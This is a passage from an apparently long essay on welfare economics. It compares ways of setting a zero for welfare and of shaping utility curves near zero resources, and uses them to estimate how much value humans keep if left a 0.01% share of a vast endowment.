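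A tenfold error in the size of the reachable universe changes the distance from affluence to the whole endowment by 1 log unit out of about 33, or 3%. If the endowment is only the solar system, the distance falls by 20 log units to 12.7. The 4 log units that humans give up under policy (C) are about an eighth of the distance for the reachable universe and almost a third of the distance for the solar system. If people never collect more than the sunlight that reaches Earth, the whole distance is 3.4 log units, and a 0.01% share would leave them poorer than affluent people are today.

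## Setting the level at which a life has zero welfare

The last section counted log units up from affluence, which doesn't require a zero. To express the value of a small share as a percentage of the value of the whole, we also need to count down from affluence to neutral consumption, the yearly consumption at which being alive is neither better nor worse for a person than being dead. Researchers have tried to estimate this level from imagined gambles between poverty and death, the extra pay people accept for dangerous work, and surveys.

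### Gambles between poverty and death

In 2014 Carl Shulman, later co-author of the 90% claim, proposed a formula for comparing the welfare of people on different incomes:

welfare = s + log(income) − log(subsistence income).

The two logarithms give the number of log units above subsistence, and Shulman put subsistence at $120 a year. The constant s is the welfare of a life at subsistence, on a scale where death or non-existence counts as zero. Shulman added s because saving lives or providing contraception changes the number of people, so it matters where zero is set.

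To find s, Shulman suggested imagining a choice between a sure life on $120 a year and a gamble that brings either death or an income of a little under $38,000. The higher income is 2.5 log units above subsistence, so it gives a welfare of s + 2.5. Suppose someone is indifferent when the gamble has an even chance of death. Then

s = ½ × 0 + ½ × (s + 2.5), so s = 2.5.

Someone who thinks less of life at subsistence might accept up to a five-sixths chance of death to escape it. Then s is one sixth of s + 2.5, so s is 0.5. In general, if q is the highest chance of death that a person would accept, s = 2.5 × (1 − q)/q. For someone who would accept at most a 20% chance, s is 10.

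Shulman applied these values to estimates of world incomes in 2008. Three of the income levels in his table show the effect.

| Position in the world income distribution | Yearly income | Welfare if s = 0.5 | Welfare if s = 2.5 | Welfare if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $315 | 0.92 | 2.92 | 10.42 |
| Median | $1,385 | 1.56 | 3.56 | 11.06 |
| 95th percentile | $25,111 | 2.82 | 4.82 | 12.32 |

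The gap between the poorest and richest of these people is 1.9 log units in every column. But the richest person's life is 3.1 times as good as the poorest person's if s is 0.5, 1.7 times as good if s is 2.5, and 1.2 times as good if s is 10.

The constant s also determines how raising incomes compares with adding people. The twenty income levels in Shulman's full table average 1.26 log units above subsistence. If everyone had $50,000 a year, roughly American output per person at the time, the average would be 2.62. That would raise total welfare by 77% if s is 0.5, but by only 12% if s is 10. With s at 10, increasing the population by 12% at the old incomes would raise the total just as much.

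Continuing the logarithmic curve below subsistence gives a neutral consumption of $120 divided by 10 to the power s, which is $38 a year for an s of 0.5 and 38 cents for an s of 2.5. Nobody could live on either amount. Shulman instead ignored incomes between zero and subsistence and gave death a welfare of zero, so welfare drops from s to zero in one step when income falls below $120.

The gambles can't produce a negative s, because someone who finds life at subsistence worse than death would choose even certain death over it. The formula is also accurate only if people are neutral about risk in welfare. Someone who dislikes such risk may refuse a deadly gamble even if life at subsistence is barely worth living, and the formula would then overstate s.

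### The price of small risks

Many people take jobs that carry a very small chance of death, though hardly anyone has to decide whether to accept a five-sixths chance. Suppose that 100,000 workers each accept an extra $100 for work that adds one chance in 100,000 of being killed. On average, the added risk will kill one of them, and together they receive an extra $10 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures the rate at which people accept money for small risks, and a worker who accepts the $100 might still refuse any amount of money for certain death.

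Landsburg's formula from the previous section turns this value into a zero. In yearly form, for a person who consumes y a year and has L years left, it is

value of life = L · y · ln(y/z),

where z is neutral consumption and ln is the natural logarithm. The more people demand for risking their lives, relative to what they consume, the further z must lie below y.

Onder, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2018), in *Equivalent income versus equivalent lifetime*, calculated neutral consumption for Syria to measure how much welfare the average Syrian lost in the civil war. No one had estimated the value of a statistical life in Syria, so they used a rule of thumb from a review of 68 studies in 13 countries, that the value is between 120 and 180 times yearly output per person. Before the war, Syrians had an average income of $2,806 and a life expectancy of 74.4 years. Dividing 120 by 74.4 gives 1.61 for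 ln(y/z), the log of the ratio of average income to neutral consumption. Average income was therefore 5.0 times neutral consumption, so neutral consumption was $559 a year. Using 180 instead of 120 lowers it to $250.

Onder and colleagues used a curve that flattens slightly more slowly than the logarithm. Their constants imply neutral levels of $425 and $124. By 2016 the war had cut the average income to $1,215 and life expectancy to 69.5 years. They calculate that those 69.5 years were as good as 36 years on the pre-war income if the zero is set at $425, and as good as 47 if it is set at $124. A year of wartime life was therefore worth 52% of a pre-war year with the higher zero and 68% with the lower one, although the incomes and the shape of the curve were the same.

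The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow calibrated a zero for Americans in their 2016 comparison of welfare across countries. They valued an American's remaining life at $6 million and set American consumption to 1, which makes its logarithm 0. This required an outer constant of 5.00 in natural logarithms, so a year of average American life is 5.00 natural units, or 2.17 log units, better than being dead. Jones's later model of AI growth and extinction risk needs the same kind of constant.

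Neutral consumption is then e⁻⁵, or 1/148, of the American level. If Americans consumed about $40,000 each, counting government services, neutral consumption was about $270 a year. A rough check supports the constant. Each year of life would be worth 5 × $40,000 = $200,000, so $6 million would pay for thirty years, a plausible remaining lifespan for someone in middle age. One copy of the paper has the constant corrected by hand to 5.2325. The same check then gives 29 years, so it doesn't show which value is right, but the correction would only lower neutral consumption to $214, a shift of 0.1 base-10 log units. Jones and Klenow also counted leisure and inequality, which would move the level a little further.

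The assumed value of life matters much more than this. If it were $10 million instead of $6 million, the constant would be 8.33 and neutral consumption would be less than $10 a year. If it were $3 million, the constant would be 2.5 and neutral consumption would be about $3,300 a year. The value of life determines the logarithm of y/z, so a moderate change in that value multiplies or divides y/z by a large factor.

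Zero can be set at $10 a year even though no one could survive on that, because the dollar figure, like Shulman's s, only expresses how much better an ordinary life is than death. Under policy (C), in which humans keep 0.01% of resources, people might be far richer than they are now. Comparing that with having everything requires knowing how far an affluent life is above zero, which is 2.17 log units if a life is valued at $6 million and 3.62 if it is valued at $10 million. Welfare levels between $10 and subsistence don't affect the comparison.

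### Short lives in poor countries

With the same constant, Jones and Klenow got the awkward result that short lives barely lower measured welfare in very poor countries such as Malawi but lower it much more in somewhat richer ones such as South Africa.

For example, suppose that lives in Malawi and South Africa are a third shorter than in the United States, and that people consume one-sixtieth as much as Americans in Malawi and one-eighth as much in South Africa. These are round numbers, roughly right for the mid-2000s. A year of life is then worth 2.17 − 1.78 = 0.39 log units in Malawi and 2.17 − 0.90 = 1.27 in South Africa. Jones and Klenow's main measure is the fraction of American consumption that would make an American life no better than a life in the other country. On this measure, losing a third of the years lowers welfare by a third of what each year is worth, which is 0.13 log units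 for Malawi and 0.42 for South Africa. Short lives therefore lower measured welfare by 26% in Malawi and by 62% in South Africa.

An alternative is to ask how much consumption would have to rise in Malawi to make life there as good as an American life, despite being a third shorter. The missing years equal half the years Malawians live, and each now counts at the American level of 2.17 log units. Each year lived must therefore provide an extra 1.09 log units, which requires a twelvefold increase in consumption on top of the increase that closes the income gap. With this method, short lives lower measured welfare by 92% in both Malawi and South Africa.

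Neither result is a mistake. The first follows from the assumption that a year on very little money is worth little to the person who lives it. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to set the zero lower, which would make Malawian years worth more. With the constant for a $10 million life, a year in Malawi would be worth 1.84 log units instead of 0.39.

In *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005) noted that incomes in different countries had not become more equal up to the 1990s. When they also counted gains in longevity, they found that inequality between countries had fallen. An added year is a gain only if income is above the neutral level, so they needed a zero too, which their calibration put at $353 a year. Their curve, like the one for Syria, flattens a little more slowly than the logarithm.

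All these calibrations extrapolate far from evidence about tiny risks. A worker who asks $100 to accept one extra chance in 100,000 of dying reveals how steeply welfare falls at the margin, and the formula is used to calculate the value of all the worker's remaining years from that. The worker may also be thinking of a spouse and children who would grieve or lose an income. If so, the value of a statistical life includes more than the worker's own welfare, and the estimated zero is too low.

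Asking people to choose between whole lives avoids relying on choices about tiny risks. In *Living Large or Long?*, Luttmer (2024) had people choose between brief descriptions of complete lives, with income and length varied at random. The choices are hypothetical, but they also show how much preferences for longevity differ within a population. In principle, such choices could locate the zero directly, because a person should prefer the shorter of two lives with the same yearly income if that income is below their neutral level.

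### Asking people where zero lies

Surveys can be used to set the zero level without reference to money. Many ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and some researchers have asked at which point on such a scale life stops being worth living. In *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, Dupret and Plant (2026) collected eight estimates of this point for the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares ways of improving wellbeing.

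| Question or method | Neutral point | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| At what point is life worse than dying? | 0.56 | 70 in Ghana and Kenya |
| When is life no longer worth living? | 1.26 | 79 in the UK |
| Trading length of life against quality | 2.00 | 75 in the UK |
| Comparing policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| At what level would you rather be alive than dead? | 2.49 | 35, probably in the UK |
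| Comparing policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| Where do satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance? | 5.30 | 128 in the UK |
| What level is minimally acceptable for an extra year of life? | 6.05 | 101, probably in the UK |

The average is 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. The weighted figure mostly reflects one survey, which put two questions to 1,800 people and supplies 88% of the answers. The wording seems to matter a great deal. Questions about death or a life worth living gave answers of 2.54 or less, while the question about the balance of satisfaction gave 5.30. The lowest answer came from the only African sample, but that sample was also asked a question no other sample was asked, so it isn't clear whether the people or the wording made the difference.

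The British Treasury's guidance on valuing wellbeing cites the estimate of 2. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on that estimate alone, because the study behind it is small and unpublished and uses a method from health economics that may not suit wellbeing scales. They recommend that analysts show how their results change with the neutral point.

Moving the neutral point can greatly change the value of extending a life. Suppose a treatment gives someone another 30 years at a satisfaction of 7. With the neutral point at 5, the gain is 2 points a year, or 60 points in all. With the neutral point at 2, it is 5 points a year, or 150. The treatment is then counted as two and a half times as valuable, though its effect on the patient is the same.

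A neutral point of 5, the middle of the scale, might seem to match the life of a person who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. It also implies that helping people live longer would be bad for them if they rate their lives below 5, as many around the world do. A neutral point of 0 avoids this implication, but then no life could be bad, not even one of constant agony, because nobody can report a satisfaction below 0. Dupret and Plant consider any particular number between 0 and 5 ad hoc.

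They also suspect that the answer depends on what wellbeing is. If it consists in happiness, the neutral point on a happiness scale should be where a person is neither happy nor unhappy, perhaps 5. If it consists in people's own judgements of their lives, people may be entitled to decide for themselves at what point life is worth continuing, so a survey average makes more sense. The two views might be compatible, because people who put the neutral point for satisfaction at 2 may believe that someone at that level would be about neutral in happiness.

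To convert these answers to incomes, suppose that someone on $50,000 a year reports a satisfaction of 7, and that each tenfold increase in income (one log unit) adds 2 points, roughly the slope between poor and rich countries in international polls. A neutral point of 2 is then 2.5 log units below $50,000, at $158 a year. The average of 2.82 corresponds to $406, and a neutral point of 5 to $5,000. According to Shulman's table, at least three-quarters of the world's people lived on less than $5,000 in 2008, so a neutral point of 5 would imply that most of humanity had lives not worth living.

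Rich countries also have advantages such as better health care and safer streets, so income alone may add less satisfaction than this slope implies. If a log unit adds only 1 point, the neutral point of 2 is 5 log units down, at an income of 50 cents a year.

### People who disagree about a life worth living

An average neutral point hides differences between people that can distort comparisons of welfare. In *Measuring Well-Being and Lives Worth Living*, Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2019) examine a problem that Onder and colleagues first identified in equivalent income, a popular measure that combines income and length of life. A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with some standard lifespan, would be exactly as good for them as their actual life.

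Suppose Ines has $4,000 a year and thinks life is worth living on anything above $1,000. Jonas has $8,000 but thinks life is worth living only above $10,000. If both live the standard lifespan, their equivalent incomes equal their actual incomes. Jonas therefore counts as better off than Ines, even though she thinks her life is worth living and he thinks his is not.

Fleurbaey and Ponthiere propose to subtract each person's own neutral income. Ines then scores $3,000 and Jonas −$2,000. With this measure, a person whose life is not worth living by their own standards always ranks below a person whose life is. The subtraction follows from an assumption about two people whose preferences are identical except that one person's are shifted up by a fixed sum of money. The assumption is that they are equally well off if they live equally long and are the same number of dollars above their neutral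 incomes.

Some would object that Jonas merely has expensive tastes, which a measure of welfare should ignore. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere point out that this reply would also require changing how equivalent income works.

Someone who accepts logarithmic utility would have to divide income by the neutral income instead of subtracting it, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose Klara has $20,000 and a neutral income of $10,000, while Ines has $4,000 and a neutral income of $1,000. Subtraction ranks Klara higher, because she is $10,000 above her neutral income and Ines is only $3,000 above hers. Division ranks Ines higher, because she has four times her neutral income, or 0.60 log units of welfare, while Klara has twice hers, or 0.30.

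If a log unit means the same for everyone, differences between people's neutral levels are easy to handle when adding up welfare. Suppose half of the population has a neutral level of $100 and the other half has one of $10,000. Their total welfare is the same as if everyone's neutral level were $1,000, because the logarithm of $1,000 is the average of the logarithms of $100 and $10,000. Using the ordinary average, $5,050, would set the common neutral level 0.7 log units too high.

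### What a neutral life is

Using gambles, wages or surveys to set the zero presupposes that there is such a thing as a neutral life. The zero is commonly placed at such a life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Philosophers have defined a neutral life in several ways, and the philosopher Campbell Brown, in *Better than nothing* (2023), finds that each definition conflicts with some view about what makes lives go well.

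A good life could be defined as one that is better for the person than never existing. Brown doubts that anything can be better or worse for someone than a world without them. He imagines Annabelle, who has a wretched life and resents her parents for conceiving her. One can coherently believe that her life is bad and deny that coming into existence harmed her, since she could not have had a better life by never existing. The definition rules this out because it treats whether her life is bad and whether coming into existence harmed her as the same question.

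Another definition weighs the good things in a life against the bad. This fits hedonism, on which pleasure is good and pain is bad, but only if a unit of each counts equally. If pain counts double, as some hedonists think, a life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain has a value of 12 − 16 = −4, and a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain has a value of 1 − 4 = −3. Comparing the amounts of pleasure and pain would make the first life good and the second bad, although the second is better. One could instead compare how good the pleasure is with how bad the pain is, but Brown sees no obvious way to explain that comparison without already knowing which lives are good overall.

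A third approach treats an empty life as neutral, such as one spent entirely in a coma, without pleasure or pain. Some people think a painless life without any pleasure is still bad, and they might have to count the absence of pleasure as bad in itself. Other theories of wellbeing don't add up good and bad things at all. For example, if a better life is simply one that it is rational to prefer, the theory gives us no way to identify an empty life.

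Brown spends most of the paper on definitions based on how a life's value changes over time, rising in good periods and falling in bad ones. He argues that these too can't reliably provide a zero unless one rules out some theories of wellbeing. Even a successful definition would leave open whether its zero is non-arbitrary, like absolute zero, or a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale.

Neutral consumption, as a yearly figure for people who are already alive, avoids part of this dispute. Brown notes that we can make sense of the last part of someone's life being better or worse than nothing, because we can compare the life with and without that part. A whole life has no earlier part to serve as a baseline. Policy (C) concerns a fixed number of living people, so it may be enough to ask whether another year on a given income would be good for them. A policy that changed how many people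 ever live would need a zero for whole lives. The distinction made little practical difference in the survey of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK, where the average neutral point was 2.39 for saving people from dying and 2.54 for saving them from non-existence.

### The zeros in dollars and log units

The next table shows, on one scale, how far each zero lies below an income of $50,000. The survey rows use the slope of 2 points per log unit.

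| How the zero was set | Neutral consumption per year | Log units below $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey neutral point of 5 | $5,000 | 1.0 |
| Onder and colleagues, low value of life | $425 | 2.1 |
| Survey average of 2.82 | $406 | 2.1 |
| Becker and colleagues | $353 | 2.2 |
| Jones and Klenow, $6 million life | $270 | 2.3 |
| Survey neutral point of 2 | $158 | 2.5 |
| Onder and colleagues, high value of life | $124 | 2.6 |
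| Shulman, s = 0.5 | $38 | 3.1 |
| Jones and Klenow's method, $10 million life | $10 | 3.7 |
| Shulman, s = 2.5 | $0.38 | 5.1 |

The rows use dollars from different years, and a dollar buys more in Syria than in the United States. Correcting for these differences would shift some rows by a few tenths of a log unit, which is small compared with the distance between the top and bottom rows.

Six of the ten zeros fall between $124 and $425, within about half a log unit of each other. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The calibrations in that range all rely on similar estimates of the value of a statistical life, and raising the American estimate from $6 million to $10 million moves its zero out of the range. The survey figures are in the range only because of the assumed slope, and halving it would move them out too.

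For a vast endowment, however, the choice among these zeros makes little difference. An equal share of the reachable universe is about 33 log units above affluence, which puts it between 34 and 38 log units above a neutral life, depending on the zero. The choice matters far more if people never collect more than the sunlight that reaches Earth. An equal share of that sunlight is 3.4 log units above affluence, which is 4.4 above neutral with the highest of these zeros and 8.5 with the lowest.

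## Choosing a curve that gives an answer at zero resources

Policy (B) leaves humans with nothing, and the logarithmic curve has no value at zero resources, even after we choose a neutral consumption. Welfare falls without limit as resources approach zero, so pure log utility makes a complete loss infinitely bad.

A logarithmic curve puts welfare at minus infinity when resources are zero, which breaks any calculation that involves a risk of losing everything. Suppose someone with a sure $10,000 a year can exchange it for a gamble that pays $10 trillion a year but has a small chance of paying nothing. Winning would add 9 log units. But any chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite, so the person should refuse even if the chance of getting nothing is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Bernoulli accepted this conclusion. By his formula, a man with 100 ducats could sensibly stake up to 99.99 of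 them on an even chance of winning a million, but anyone who stakes a whole fortune "acts like a simpleton", whatever the prize.

Only an income of exactly zero causes this trouble, because the logarithm falls slowly as income shrinks. If the bad outcome has a one-in-a-million chance and pays a tiny income instead of nothing, the gamble is worth taking unless that income is less than a dollar divided by 10 to the power of about nine million. Under pure log utility, such an income is infinitely better than none, although the person would starve on either.

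### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known example of this failure comes from the economics of climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in about two centuries. Let today's consumption be 1 and future consumption C. Weitzman used a family of curves on which an extra unit adds welfare in proportion to 1/C^η. The exponent η (eta) is the curvature, which economists also call relative risk aversion. The logarithm has a curvature of 1, and Weitzman considered 2 plausible. The amount worth giving up is

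β × (the average of 1/C^η over all possible futures),

where β is a discount for the delay.

Suppose log C follows a bell curve of known width. Very low values of C are then so improbable that the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so they should average over all the widths that might have produced them. This averaging creates a fat tail, in which the probability of a disaster shrinks only as a power of its size, measured by the fall in log C. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially with the size of the disaster, faster than the probability shrinks, so the average is infinite however many observations there are. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It covers every curve whose curvature stays above zero as consumption approaches zero, including the logarithm.

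Thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions can look alike near the middle. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares one thin-tailed and one fat-tailed distribution for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of 10°C or more is 7 in 10 million with the thin tail and 1.4% with the fat one.

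With a curvature of 2, average welfare in Weitzman's model is minus infinity. Under log utility, it is the average of log C, which is finite once there are more than a few observations. An infinite loss then requires some chance of exactly zero consumption. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, points out that any such chance produces an infinite loss if the curvature is 1 or more near zero. Millner also thinks the chance is real, because standard climate models imply that people would still be consuming something at an average temperature high enough to boil blood, and a more sensible model would have consumption reach zero well before that.

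### Replies to the theorem

Some critics accepted that the first guaranteed unit may be infinitely valuable but denied that this matters for policy. Once people have set something aside for the future, the worst case is no longer zero, and further units have a finite value. So the theorem doesn't imply that people should give up everything they have. Millner replies that this argument works only if people can transfer something to the future with certainty, and climate damage might destroy whatever they set aside.

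Others questioned the fat tails. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption doesn't seem fat-tailed enough for the theorem to apply. There may also be a physical limit to how much the planet can warm by any given date. Millner notes that this limit rises with time, so it could eventually exceed whatever temperature would end all consumption.

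Millner finds the objection to the curve itself convincing. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that might hit the Earth and people could deflect for $10 trillion. A curve that falls to minus infinity implies that they should pay even if the probability of a hit is 10 to the power of minus a million. Nordhaus proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) likewise argues that the value of an extra unit of consumption should become very large, but not infinite, as consumption approaches zero. In its simple model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T). With a curvature of 2, the average value of an extra unit is 13 if the distribution of warming is thin-tailed and infinite if it is fat-tailed. If the value stops rising once warming reaches 10°C, when people have lost 91% of their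 consumption, the averages become 12.6 and 12.8, so the fat tail makes little difference.

Weitzman replied that infinity was a "side show". The real problem, he said, is that the answer depends on details of the cap that nobody knows. Pindyck's model supports him. If the value stops rising at 30°C instead, the fat-tailed average is 27.6, and at 100°C it is 63, while the thin-tailed average is 13 in both cases. With a curvature of 1, which is log utility, the averages are only 3 and 4 even without a cap. In this model, log utility is much less sensitive to extreme disasters than the curves Weitzman and Pindyck had in mind, as long as consumption never reaches exactly zero.

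### Possessions, death and subsistence

Bernoulli avoided zero by counting food, clothing, comforts, luxuries and the capacity to earn as possessions, the last being most people's largest. In this sense, he wrote, there is "nobody who can be said to possess nothing at all" unless he starves to death. He gives the example of a beggar who collects ten ducats a year and would hardly accept 50 ducats to give up begging and all other work for good, because he would starve once he had spent them. If the beggar would accept 100, Bernoulli counts his fortune as 100 ducats, although most people would say he owns nothing.

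This is a good answer for ordinary gambles, since people who lose their savings can usually still work or beg. But policy (B) raises the one case Bernoulli excepted, the person who starves. The ability to earn might not protect people either, because it would be worth very little if software could do every job for less than the cost of a person's food.

Another approach is to end the curve at subsistence and give death a separate value, as Shulman's formula does. Weitzman's model also has a floor, which he derived from the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth 100 times yearly consumption and the curvature is 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. With a logarithmic curve, which falls much more slowly, the same value of life would put the floor at 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of present consumption.

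A cut-off makes policy (B) no worse than death, which seems right. But it requires us to judge how bad death is compared with poverty, and some people refuse to do that. Wakker reports that when health researchers offer gambles with immediate death as the bad outcome, they often find people who won't accept any risk of dying. Those answers are consistent with zero being infinitely bad, and researchers can't use them to measure how good other outcomes are. Wakker recommends replacing death with a milder bad outcome.

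If we apply a cut-off to a whole society, we must also decide how to count the people who die. Millner calls it "manifestly absurd" to let consumption fall to zero while the population stays the same. One alternative Millner favours is to add up each living person's welfare minus a fixed critical level. If everyone dies, there is nothing to add up, so the total is zero instead of minus infinity.

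Economists also sometimes subtract the subsistence amount m before taking the logarithm, which gives log(x − m), so only income above subsistence counts. If m is $120 a year, going from $130 to $140 adds as much welfare as going from $50,120 to $100,120, because both steps double the income above subsistence. Wakker mentions a study of Indian farmers that similarly set the zero of the scale at the minimum consumption needed to survive.

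This may describe the caution of very poor people better than the plain logarithm does, but it makes the original problem worse. The curve falls to minus infinity at $120 a year instead of at zero, and is undefined below that. Any chance of an income of exactly $120 would outweigh any possible gain. Shulman noticed that some people in his data reported incomes below $120. Those figures may be unreliable, but it is hard to accept a curve on which such people's lives are infinitely bad or impossible.

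### Adding an amount inside the logarithm

The remaining repair is an inner constant, an amount k added to resources before taking the logarithm. Dividing by k as well makes the curve start at zero:

welfare = log(1 + x/k).

The next table compares it with the other curves, using $120 for subsistence, m and k, and Shulman's s of 2.5 for the cut-off.

| Yearly income | Pure logarithm | Cut off at subsistence | Subsistence subtracted | Inner constant |
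|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | no value | 0 | no value | 0 |
| $60 | −0.30 | 0 | no value | 0.18 |
| $120 | 0 | 2.50 | no value | 0.30 |
| $132 | 0.04 | 2.54 | −1.00 | 0.32 |
| $1,200 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| $120,000 | 3.00 | 5.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Well below k, the inner-constant curve is almost a straight line. Doubling resources from a tenth of k to a fifth nearly doubles welfare, from 0.041 to 0.079. Well above k, the curve is almost exactly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about one log unit. So k is roughly the level of resources at which diminishing returns set in.

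Bernoulli's example of the beggar already includes an inner constant. If the beggar counts his earning capacity as 100 ducats, his welfare depends on log(100 + cash). This is the same curve with k set to 100 ducats and a different outer constant. Wakker notes that finance researchers have added initial wealth to gains in this way, and that curves with an inner constant are popular in happiness research.

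Because the curve has a value at zero, having nothing can now serve as the reference level. The kept fraction for policy (C) is then the welfare of the small share divided by the welfare of the whole endowment. With E as the endowment per person,

kept fraction = log(1 + E/(10,000k)) / log(1 + E/k).

| Inner constant k | Calculation in log units | Kept fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Present affluence, if E is the reachable universe | 28.7 / 32.7 | 88% |
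| 10⁻⁸ of E | 4.0 / 8.0 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁴ of E | 0.301 / 4.0 | 7.5% |
| E itself | 0.0000434 / 0.301 | 0.014% |

Humans keep nearly all the welfare that the universe could give them if diminishing returns set in at about present affluence, but very little if they set in only at the level of the small share itself. If k is as large as the whole endowment, returns hardly diminish, and 0.01% of the resources brings little more than 0.01% of the welfare.

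The lower rows don't require unusual preferences if the endowment is small. Suppose people only ever collect the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is 24 million watts per person. A 0.01% share of that is 2,400 watts, about the world's average energy use per person today. If diminishing returns begin at that level, the share is worth about 7.5% as much as the whole endowment. If k is instead 10,000 watts, the energy use per person in an affluent country, the share is worth about 3% as much.

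Reaching Shulman and Bostrom's 90% still takes 40 log units, now counted from k. If the endowment is the reachable universe and an affluent person consumes $50,000 a year, k would have to be a quarter of a cent a year. The 88% result is close to their figure, but no plausible standard of living is low enough to give exactly 90%.

An inner constant removes the infinity, but its size can still greatly affect the answer when people face disasters. Millner calculated the value of an extra guaranteed unit in Weitzman's problem, using a very fat tail and a similar curve that bends more steeply, with a curvature of 4 at high consumption. Raising the inner constant from 0.4% of present consumption to four times present consumption lowered the value by a factor of about 100 million. Further increases made little difference. Millner takes this as a reason to prefer a large inner constant, but the convenience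 of a stable answer is not evidence that people's welfare has that shape.

Giving each person a finite loss at zero doesn't guarantee a finite loss for society either. Millner describes a population in which everyone has an inner constant but people differ in how steeply their curves fall, with no upper limit on the steepness. People with very steep curves are extremely rare, but their losses can be so large that total welfare falls to minus infinity while everyone still has something to consume. Millner concedes that such extreme people may not exist.

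### What choices reveal about the inner constant

An inner constant affects choices, unlike an outer one, so we can in principle measure it. One of Bernoulli's examples shows how. Caius, a merchant, is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to Petersburg at a time of year when five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the average loss is 500. Bernoulli calculates that Caius should buy the insurance if the rest of his fortune is less than 5,043 rubles.

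If the inner constant k is 1,000 rubles, Caius should choose as if he were 1,000 rubles richer, so he should buy insurance only if the rest of his fortune is less than 4,043 rubles. If k is more than 5,043 rubles, he should refuse insurance at that price however poor he is. A researcher who knew the fortunes of many such merchants could estimate k from who buys insurance, provided they all know the risks and choose by the same curve.

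People buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average, so k can't be astronomically large for the things that money buys today. If k were 10⁻⁴ of each person's share of the reachable universe, everyone now alive would be on the straight part of the curve and would judge a gamble over a year's income only by its average payoff. The lower rows of the table therefore seem to conflict with ordinary behaviour when the endowment is vast.

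However, people's choices today can't tell us much about goods that nobody can yet buy, such as Bostrom's extended life and greater mental powers. To represent them, we could add a second term with a far larger inner constant:

welfare = log(1 + x/k₁) + 10 × log(1 + x/k₂).

Suppose k₁ is present affluence and k₂ is 10⁻⁴ of the reachable universe. The small share is then worth 28.7 + 3.0 = 31.7 log units and the whole is worth 32.7 + 40.0 = 72.7, so humans keep 44% of the value of the whole. The weight of 10 is arbitrary. At present incomes the second term is far too small to affect any choice, so no experiment on people with ordinary incomes could show whether the weight should be 10 or zero.

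### Small changes in curvature

Weitzman's family of curves also provides a test of the logarithm itself. When the curvature η is not 1, welfare measured from present affluence is

(x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η),

where x is resources as a multiple of present affluence. The next table uses a whole endowment 33 log units above affluence, which puts the small share 29 log units above it. The last column shows how much of the full gain comes from the first tenfold increase.

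| Curvature | Kept fraction for a 0.01% share | Part of the full gain from the first tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | almost none |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.013% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 88% | 3% |
| 1.1 | 99.9% | 21% |
| 2 | almost 100% | 90% |

With logarithmic welfare, which has a curvature of 1, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of welfare. If the curvature is below 1, each tenfold increase adds more than the one before, and if it is above 1, each adds less and total welfare approaches a ceiling. These differences build up over 33 factors of ten, so changing the curvature by 0.1 in either direction matters a lot.

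Data on life satisfaction can't distinguish such similar curves. Shulman's world incomes for 2008 span only 2.3 log units from the 5th percentile to the 99.5th, which is 7% of the distance to the whole endowment. If satisfaction rises by 4 points between $500 and $50,000, the logarithm predicts that 2 of those points come by $5,000, while curvatures of 0.9 and 1.1 predict 1.77 and 2.23. Differences in health, government or how people use the scale could easily hide a quarter of a point, yet the two curves imply that humans keep 40% or 99.9%.

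Within the range of incomes researchers have studied, the logarithm fits quite well. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth published a study of about 33,000 working adults in the United States, who reported on their phones how they felt and how satisfied they were with their lives. Both rose roughly in line with the logarithm of income, from about $15,000 to $480,000 a year. In 2023 he reanalysed the data with Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers, and they found that happiness levelled off at high incomes only among the least happy people, and rose faster than the logarithm among the happiest.

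Killingsworth's range is 1.5 log units. He found that people with higher incomes are happier, but that may be partly because healthy and cheerful people earn more. The scales also have a maximum. If a log unit adds 2 points, someone who rates their life 7 out of 10 on $50,000 a year will reach 10 at about $1.6 million, and the scale can't show whether their welfare keeps rising after that.

Choices under risk suggest a much wider range of curvatures. Pindyck says 2 and 3 are well within the consensus range, and Wakker gives about 2 as the usual value in macroeconomics and finance. But laboratory experiments with stakes of up to $200 usually suggest a curvature between 0 and 1. A study of insurance deductibles found that the median person's curvature was between 0 and 1, while the average was above 46.

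Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what researchers count as a person's resources. In one of Wakker's examples, someone facing an even chance of $200 or $400 would accept a sure $299, a dollar less than the average. If only the $200 and $400 count, this choice requires a curvature of 0.06. If the calculation also includes $100,000 the person has in the bank, it requires a curvature of 20. A curvature estimated from small bets is therefore a poor guide to how much a galaxy would be worth to someone.

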